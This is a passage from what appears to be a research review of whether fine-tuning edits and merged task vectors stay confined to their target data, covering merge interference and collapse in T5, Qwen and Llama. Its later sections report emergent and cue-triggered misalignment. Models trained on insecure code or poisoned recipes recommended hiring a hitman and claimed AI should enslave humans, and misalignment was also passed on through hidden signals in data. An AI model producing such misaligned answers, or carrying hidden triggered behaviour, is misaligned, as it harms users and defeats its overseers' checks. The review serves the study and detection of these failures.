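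On CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, raising λ from 0 to 10 reduced the gap in outputs from 1.47 to 1.12 and left accuracy at about 80%. Raising λ to 50 reduced the gap only slightly more, to 1.06, and lowered accuracy to 74.6%. On SST-2, weak penalties increased the gap, from 2.79 without a penalty to 3.40 with λ at 0.1, and the gap fell below 2.79 only once λ reached 5. The penalty kept the weights closer to their starting point in every case, including those where the gap grew, so a smaller edit is not always more linear.

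There is less evidence from larger models. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) tests whether training is nearly linear on LLaMA-3-8B, which has about 64 times as many weights as RoBERTa-base.

 

*Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) builds a training method on the same linear approximation and cites earlier experiments to support it. Neither result shows how T5 behaves when it trains for thousands of steps on full datasets. Iurada and colleagues tested directly for linear behavior, but only on CLIP.

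#### Tasks that take CLIP out of the linear regime

The CLIP results suggest a link between pre-training and linearity. Fine-tuning with TaLoS left the linear regime on GTSRB, MNIST and SVHN, three tasks that Iurada and colleagues suspect are a poor match for CLIP's pre-training.

Zero-shot accuracy partly supports this. ViT-B/32 scores lowest on SVHN and GTSRB, but it scores higher on MNIST than on EuroSAT or DTD, and TaLoS did stay close to linear on those last two. Training CLIP on digits also caused some of its worst side effects, notably on satellite images.

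A poor match with pre-training may therefore make edits less linear and increase interference. If this were also true of T5, its low starting scores would predict a lot of interference, unless those scores mostly reflect unfamiliar wording.

### The loss on T5-Large

Near-linear fine-tuning cannot explain the effect of linearization on T5-Large. The next table shows the average accuracy of the separate fine-tuned models, estimated from Iurada and colleagues' results by dividing merged accuracy by normalized accuracy.

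| Model | Separate models, ordinary (%) | Separate models, linearized (%) | Change in normalized accuracy from linearization (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 93 | 89 | +8.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 94 | 92 | +10.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | 96 | 95 | +2.9 |
| T5-Small | 74 | 74 | −1.4 |
| T5-Base | 82 | 81 | +1.5 |
| T5-Large | 88 | 88 | −6.3 |

If ordinary fine-tuning of T5-Large were nearly linear, the change in the last column would be close to zero. The changes for T5-Small and T5-Base are small enough to fit this explanation, but T5-Large lost 6.3 points. Larger CLIP models stay closer to their linear approximation, so linearization should have affected T5-Large less than the smaller T5 models.

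The loss also has a different cause than in the ImageNet classifier, where the linearized specialists were much less accurate than the ordinary ones. The linearized T5-Large specialists were about as accurate as the ordinary ones, and merging them caused the loss.

One possible reason is that the linearized model had to move its weights further to fit the tasks, because its gradients could not adapt during training. Larger edits would have larger side effects. Comparing the lengths of the two sets of task vectors would test this.

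### Do T5's tasks share more low-sensitivity parameters?

TaLoS assumes that tasks share their low-sensitivity parameters. If that were truer of T5 than of CLIP, it might explain why T5's edits interfere less. Iurada and colleagues checked this assumption by selecting the 10% of weights with the lowest sensitivity on each task. They measured the overlap between two selections as the number of weights in both divided by the number in at least one. This ratio is 1 for identical selections and about 0.05 for random ones.

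The overlap was above 0.7 in ViT-B/32 and between 0.3 and 0.5 in T5-Small. This means that a pair of image tasks shared more than 82% of their selected weights, while a pair of text tasks shared between 46% and 67%. This comparison doesn't use accuracy, so T5's low starting scores can't hide a difference as they can in the pruning test.

Some of the overlap may come from the layout of the network. The selected weights are mostly in the query and key matrices, which hold roughly a fifth of the weights that TaLoS can choose from in T5-Small. Two random selections within those matrices would overlap by about 0.33. In ViT-B/32, where the share is about a sixth, they would overlap by about 0.43. The overlap between image tasks is clearly above the level expected from random selection, while some pairs of text tasks barely reach it.

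The overlap in low-sensitivity parameters increased with model size for both images and text. For T5, the benefit of TaLoS also increased with size. TaLoS raised merged accuracy over ordinary fine-tuning by 0 points for T5-Small, 1.7 for T5-Base and 3.7 for T5-Large. Shared low-sensitivity parameters may therefore help to explain how well TaLoS works on T5. They can't explain why T5-Small showed so little interference after ordinary fine-tuning, because ordinary fine-tuning changes other weights too.

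## Do edits to large generative language models stay on their target data?

In the tests so far, T5 chose its answers from short lists, which may have hidden some interference between its tasks. A model that writes free text gives researchers more to measure, because it assigns a probability to every possible next word. Tests on such models show that edits to language models do not naturally stay localized. Merging two edits changes outputs on prompts that belong to neither task, and training a chat model to write insecure code can change its answers to questions about marriage or boredom.

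### The interaction ratio

Zhu and colleagues studied Alibaba's Qwen2.5, in versions with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion weights, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They trained separate LoRA adapters for math, code, general instructions and safety, using 3,000 examples per task and three random seeds. They then merged the task vectors in pairs and compared each merged model with the additive prediction described earlier, which combines the outputs of the two single-edit models. They compared the probabilities for the first token of the reply, which is a word or part of a word.

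The interaction ratio is

R = average of JSD(merged, additive prediction) / average of JSD(merged, pre-trained)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, from 0 if they are identical to about 0.69 if they do not overlap. The denominator is the total shift that the merged edits cause, so R expresses the interaction between the vectors relative to that shift. The averages cover 60 prompts of one kind and 36 combinations of coefficients from 0.2 to 1.2. Zhu and colleagues first rescaled all vectors to the same length, since a short vector can look additive because it has little effect.

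The main comparison is between code with math and code with safety, two pairs that share the same code vector. The table gives the results for the 1.5-billion-weight model.

| Prompts | Code + math: total shift | Code + math: R (%) | Code + safety: total shift | Code + safety: R (%) | Difference in R (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.140 | 2.5 | 0.197 | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| Instructions | 0.063 | 1.7 | 0.175 | 9.3 | 7.6 |
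| Safety | 0.047 | 4.2 | 0.310 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Math | 0.081 | 2.9 | 0.186 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

On code prompts, the code vector interacts much more with the safety vector than with the math vector, but math prompts show no measurable difference. For comparison, R was at most 0.5% when the second vector was random, and 9.3% on code prompts when both vectors came from the same task with different seeds.

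The difference on code prompts also appeared in the other models, at 6.2 points for the smallest Qwen2.5, 9.5 for the largest and 4.9 for Llama. The difference was 4.4 points when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights of the smallest model instead of using LoRA, so LoRA did not cause it.

A low R means that two vectors are nearly additive, but the total shifts are more informative about localization. Merging the code and safety vectors shifted the output on math prompts by 0.186, more than twice as far as merging the code and math vectors did. If the edits affected only their target data, the code and safety merge would have caused no shift, because neither code nor safety training is about math. Both merges contain the same code vector, so the safety vector probably caused most of the extra shift. Some of the extra shift may be a change in how replies begin, because the measurement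 covers only the first token.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether they could predict the interaction between new pairs of tasks. Before training on summarization and translation, they predicted that both tasks would interact more with safety and instructions than with math. All eight comparisons matched the prediction when averaged over six kinds of prompt. But only four did on code prompts alone, and only three on math prompts alone, so a ranking of task pairs that is correct on average may not hold for a particular kind of input.

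### The format of the prompt

The adapters were trained on examples in the Alpaca template, a fixed text that introduces an instruction and asks for a response. To test whether this mattered, Zhu and colleagues put the same 60 public coding prompts into different formats. The difference in R between the two pairs was 6.9 points without a template and 0.3 points in the Alpaca template. It was 12.5 points in ChatML, a chat template the adapters had not been trained on, although the researchers had predicted it would shrink there too.

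They also ran programs that the models wrote. The corresponding contrast in the share of correct programs was 4.1 percentage points on one benchmark, with a 95% interval from −2.4 to 12.6, and −0.1 on another. Neither result clearly shows the interaction, but the first interval includes sizable effects on the share of correct programs.

In a companion paper, *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, Zhu (2026) found that the Alpaca template lowered R by increasing its denominator, the total shift, about 13-fold, from 0.025 to 0.32. The interaction did not shrink. For instance, if the interaction were 0.002 both with and without the template, R would fall from 8% to 0.6%. Two other instruction templates had the same effect, but a neutral text of similar length did not.

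The edits therefore have a much larger effect in the format they were trained in, so the template is in practice part of their target data. A researcher who measures only R in that format could conclude that two edits hardly interact, even though they interact as much as before. But the template does not always lower R. In the same template, R rose from 0.003 with two merged vectors to 0.82 with six.

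### What makes a merged model collapse?

In a merge collapse, the merged model does far worse than the specialists, and sometimes worse than the model they all started from. Zhu tested whether interaction between the vectors causes this by removing the interaction inside the network. For a merge of A and B, the merged model's activations at a chosen layer became

h_A + h_B − h₀

where h_A and h_B are the activations with one edit each, and h₀ those of the pre-trained model. If interaction caused the collapse, this should have repaired it. It repaired none of it in the smaller model, and at most 4% in the 7-billion-weight model.

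Zhu's result points instead to each vector's individual effects. It does not separate side effects on other tasks from the damage a vector can do to its own task when applied at the wrong strength.

Zhu then compared four merging methods on models that had collapsed to different degrees. The methods' task scores ranged widely, but R, computed against the same additive prediction for all four, was almost identical. Measures based on activations ranked the methods in nearly or exactly the same order as their task scores. One of these measures, which compares the merged model's activations with a specialist's, is close to representation drift. A random ranking of four methods has a 1 in 24 chance of being exactly right, so the evidence depends on the result repeating across seeds and model sizes.

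*An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (Cao, Ran and colleagues, 2026) also found that activations predicted merging losses. The study fine-tuned eight models, including three sizes of T5, on eight GLUE tasks and merged the results with five methods. The average loss depended heavily on the task but did not differ significantly between methods.

They next merged every pair of Qwen2.5-3B specialists. For four of the five merging methods, the distance between two specialists' last-layer activations correlated with the loss from merging them. Four measures of conflict between the task vectors, such as how often their signs disagree, did not correlate significantly with that loss. But the test used only 28 pairs, built from eight models, so it could easily have missed a weak relationship.

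The distance also mixes intended effects with side effects, because Cao and colleagues computed it on examples from all eight tasks, including the two that the specialists had trained on. Even two perfectly localized edits would differ on those two tasks.

The same study makes a rare direct comparison of T5 with newer text generators. Merging with task arithmetic lowered accuracy relative to the specialists by 29.5% for T5-Base, 34.4% for T5-Large and 19.4% for T5-XL, and by 13.6% to 22.0% for the five Llama and Qwen models. These results give no sign that T5's edits interfere less, but losses varied too much between tasks to prove that T5 is worse.

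These scores have the same weakness as the earlier text tests, because seven of the eight tasks have only two possible answers. All five merges of Qwen2.5-7B scored exactly 63.2% on QQP, as they would if each always gave the same answer. On WNLI, Qwen2.5-14B fell from 84.5% to 11.3%, far below chance.

#### Predicting collapse from the weights

Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, found a warning sign that requires only the weights. For K specialists merged by averaging their task vectors and multiplying by a coefficient c, their score is

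c · √(V / K)

V is the variance of each weight's change across the task vectors, averaged over the weights in the network's multilayer perceptron layers. If two vectors change a weight by 0.03 and −0.01, the mean change is 0.01 and the variance is 0.0004.

Of 22 merges, seven were destructive, meaning the merged model performed far worse than the original, and 15 were harmless. The score exceeded a fixed threshold for five of the destructive merges and none of the harmless ones. Lee and colleagues predicted 14 outcomes before evaluating the merges and got 12 right. They missed two destructive merges, one between a math model and a finance model and the other between two versions of a coding model.

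Lee and colleagues agree with Cao and colleagues that sign conflict is a poor predictor of collapse. In their data, more disagreement in sign went with less collapse. The overall size of the vectors separated merges that collapsed from those that didn't about as well as their variance did, so large edits may be a bigger danger than conflicting ones. In a controlled experiment that fits this explanation, the researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on Japanese web text and another on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens each, merging them was harmless. After up to a billion more at five times the learning rate, each copy was better in its own field, but the merged model scored 20.3 points below the original.

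The proposed remedy, PRISM, averages the vectors and removes all but the largest changes. On a merge of a math and a coding model, it raised the average score from 49.5% to 67.8%, but the unedited model already scored 68.0%. PRISM shrank the averaged edit to 2.2% of its original size, and scaling the whole edit down to that size without removing any changes gave 68.1%. Most of the repair therefore came from nearly undoing the edit, although PRISM scored slightly above the original model on coding tests.

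### Narrow training that causes broad misalignment

A single edit can also have wide effects. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, which Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported in a February 2025 preprint and published in 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests.

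The researchers then asked eight questions unrelated to coding, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original never did. For example, the fine-tuned model recommended hiring a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband, and claimed that AI should enslave humans. The newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about half the time after the same training, while weaker models rarely did.

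Three controls narrow down the cause:

- Models trained in the same way on secure code did not become broadly misaligned.
- Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply with them, but did not show the same behavior on harmless questions.
- Models trained on the same insecure code did not become misaligned on these questions if the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security.

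Betley and colleagues conclude that the intent implied by the training data matters, as well as its content.

This is a clear failure of localization, because the training data contained only coding requests but the answers to personal and political questions changed. The secure-code control does not show that its edit stayed localized, because it may also have changed answers to unrelated questions in harmless ways, which a harm score would not measure.

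The effect also occurs with training data other than code. In other researchers' tests, training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips made up to 40% of answers misaligned. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that a model can become misaligned by training on number sequences that a misaligned model generated, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations such as 666. Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a model that had only been pre-trained, so it does not require earlier safety training.

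#### Why the effect spreads

The most likely explanation is that very different prompts activate some of the same features inside the network. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o, found with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into simpler components. In pre-training text, this feature responded most strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters. If training on insecure code strengthens such a feature, it can affect the model's response to any prompt on which the model adopts a character, including that of a helpful assistant.

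Experiments that directly change the features support this. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) strengthened single features in four open models without fine-tuning, and as many as 62% of answers became misaligned. Changing features in misaligned models brought the misalignment rate back to nearly normal. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that narrow fine-tuning moved activations in similar directions on training prompts and on unrelated test questions.

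*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced broad misalignment from narrow training. A few good examples seemed to remove it almost at once, but mostly because the responses differed in length. After equalizing the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make the same models misaligned and then aligned again. They found little evidence of a stable internal sign of misalignment. These results cast doubt on how lasting the change is, but not on the finding that narrow training can affect unrelated answers.

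### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

Betley and colleagues also trained models to be misaligned only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, such as a certain word. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Conditional misalignment* that this can happen without anyone planting a trigger.

In one experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes. All the fish recipes, 20% of the total, contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, and it did as well as the original model on a test of truthfulness. But when a user's complaint about being bored on a road trip was changed to a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. When the user asked how to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry", 4.3% were.

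In another experiment, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when the same questions came with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, models trained on data with 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. Training on insecure code first and then on 10,000 good conversations did not reliably remove the misalignment.

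The cue also matters for one of the original controls, in which models seemed safe after training on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. When Dubiński and colleagues mentioned an educational purpose in the test questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers after this training too.

Mixing in other data makes the edit more localized, since it affects fewer prompts. But which prompts it affects depends on superficial cues instead of the task. For example, it affects a message from a bored user on a fishing trip, who isn't asking for a recipe, and a question about money that has to be answered as a Python string but isn't a coding request. The misaligned answers were also more extreme than anything in the training data.

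As in the results of Zhu and colleagues, the edits had a larger effect when the prompt resembled the training data. That larger effect made interference look smaller in their results because R divides by it, but it raised the misalignment rate, which counts it directly. Researchers therefore need to test localization both with and without cues from the training data, and to report the total change as well as any ratio.

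### Traces on unrelated text

A model's answers may look normal even if fine-tuning has changed its activations on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) looked for such changes in 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Some had learned false facts, some had become misaligned after training on bad advice, and others had learned to hide a secret word or to favor cats.

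The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated the average difference into words, which in most cases were clearly linked to the training data. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments". Adding the difference to the model's activations while it wrote made it produce text similar to its training data. An AI agent with access to these results worked out the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could only question the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

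Such a difference need not change the model's output, so Minder and colleagues tested whether it does. In three models trained on false facts, they removed the change in activations along the average difference. Predictions on the training data got worse in all three, so the change had helped there. On unrelated web text, predictions improved in two of the three, so fine-tuning had harmed those models' output outside its target data. This is also a failure of localization. The third model's result was unclear because almost any such intervention disrupted it.

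Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting causes these traces. When every training example is about cake, a model can reduce its loss by shifting its activations toward cake on every input, because there are no examples on other topics to penalize the shift. Adding one random web text for every ten training examples reduced the traces substantially. With equal amounts of web text and training examples, the agent could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the training. But in one of the three models tested, the extra data also made the false facts harder to learn.

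This works much like DELTA's penalty for drift on general data, which also improved localization. But weaker traces on random text do not rule out effects that appear only when a prompt contains a certain cue. If a model becomes misaligned only when a prompt mentions fish, its average difference from the original over 10,000 web pages would be very small, because few of those pages are about fish.

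Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no readable traces. Minder and colleagues therefore warn against treating narrowly trained research models as typical of deployed models. Chat training may still change activations a great deal, but in ways that differ from text to text and cancel out in the average.

### When a wide effect is the goal

Some edits should affect inputs unlike their training data. In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, Fierro and Roger use task vectors to change a model's general behavior, such as its tendency to flatter users. They fine-tune one copy of the model on examples of the behavior and another on examples of its opposite, both from a narrow set of simple questions. The edit is the difference between the two task vectors:

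w = τ₊ − τ₋

Changes that both copies share, such as adapting to the question format, should largely cancel. Adding w strengthens the behavior, and subtracting w weakens it.

Fierro and Roger compared this with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations while it runs. On questions quite different from the training examples, changing the weights affected flattery more than activation steering did, especially in the content of the answers and not only their tone. In another test, they trained a model on school math problems that it should never refuse, then used examples of extremely harmful requests to build a vector for refusal. Adding this vector to the weights made the model also refuse harmful requests written in the style of math problems, while activation steering with the same data did not work.

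Under the strict definition, these edits fail localization just as fine-tuning on insecure code does, but their intended targets are broader. Someone who wants less flattery wants it in every conversation, so the target includes any prompt where flattery is possible, and less flattery on unfamiliar questions is generalization they want. The same applies to the vectors for helpfulness and conciseness that Sommariva and colleagues merged in a small Llama model. By contrast, someone who trains a model on coding requests doesn't intend to change its advice on marriage.

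Fierro and Roger's results also suggest that the wanted and unwanted effects have a similar basis in the weights. They built a vector for "evil" behavior and compared its direction with the weight changes from other fine-tuning runs. With a few exceptions, they could tell from the similarity which runs had used data that cause emergent misalignment, without needing to find a prompt that revealed the misalignment.

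An edit with a broad target can still affect skills outside it, for example if reducing flattery also made a model worse at arithmetic. Fierro and Roger checked for side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests, so their results are much stronger evidence that the edits work on new inputs than that they preserve other skills.
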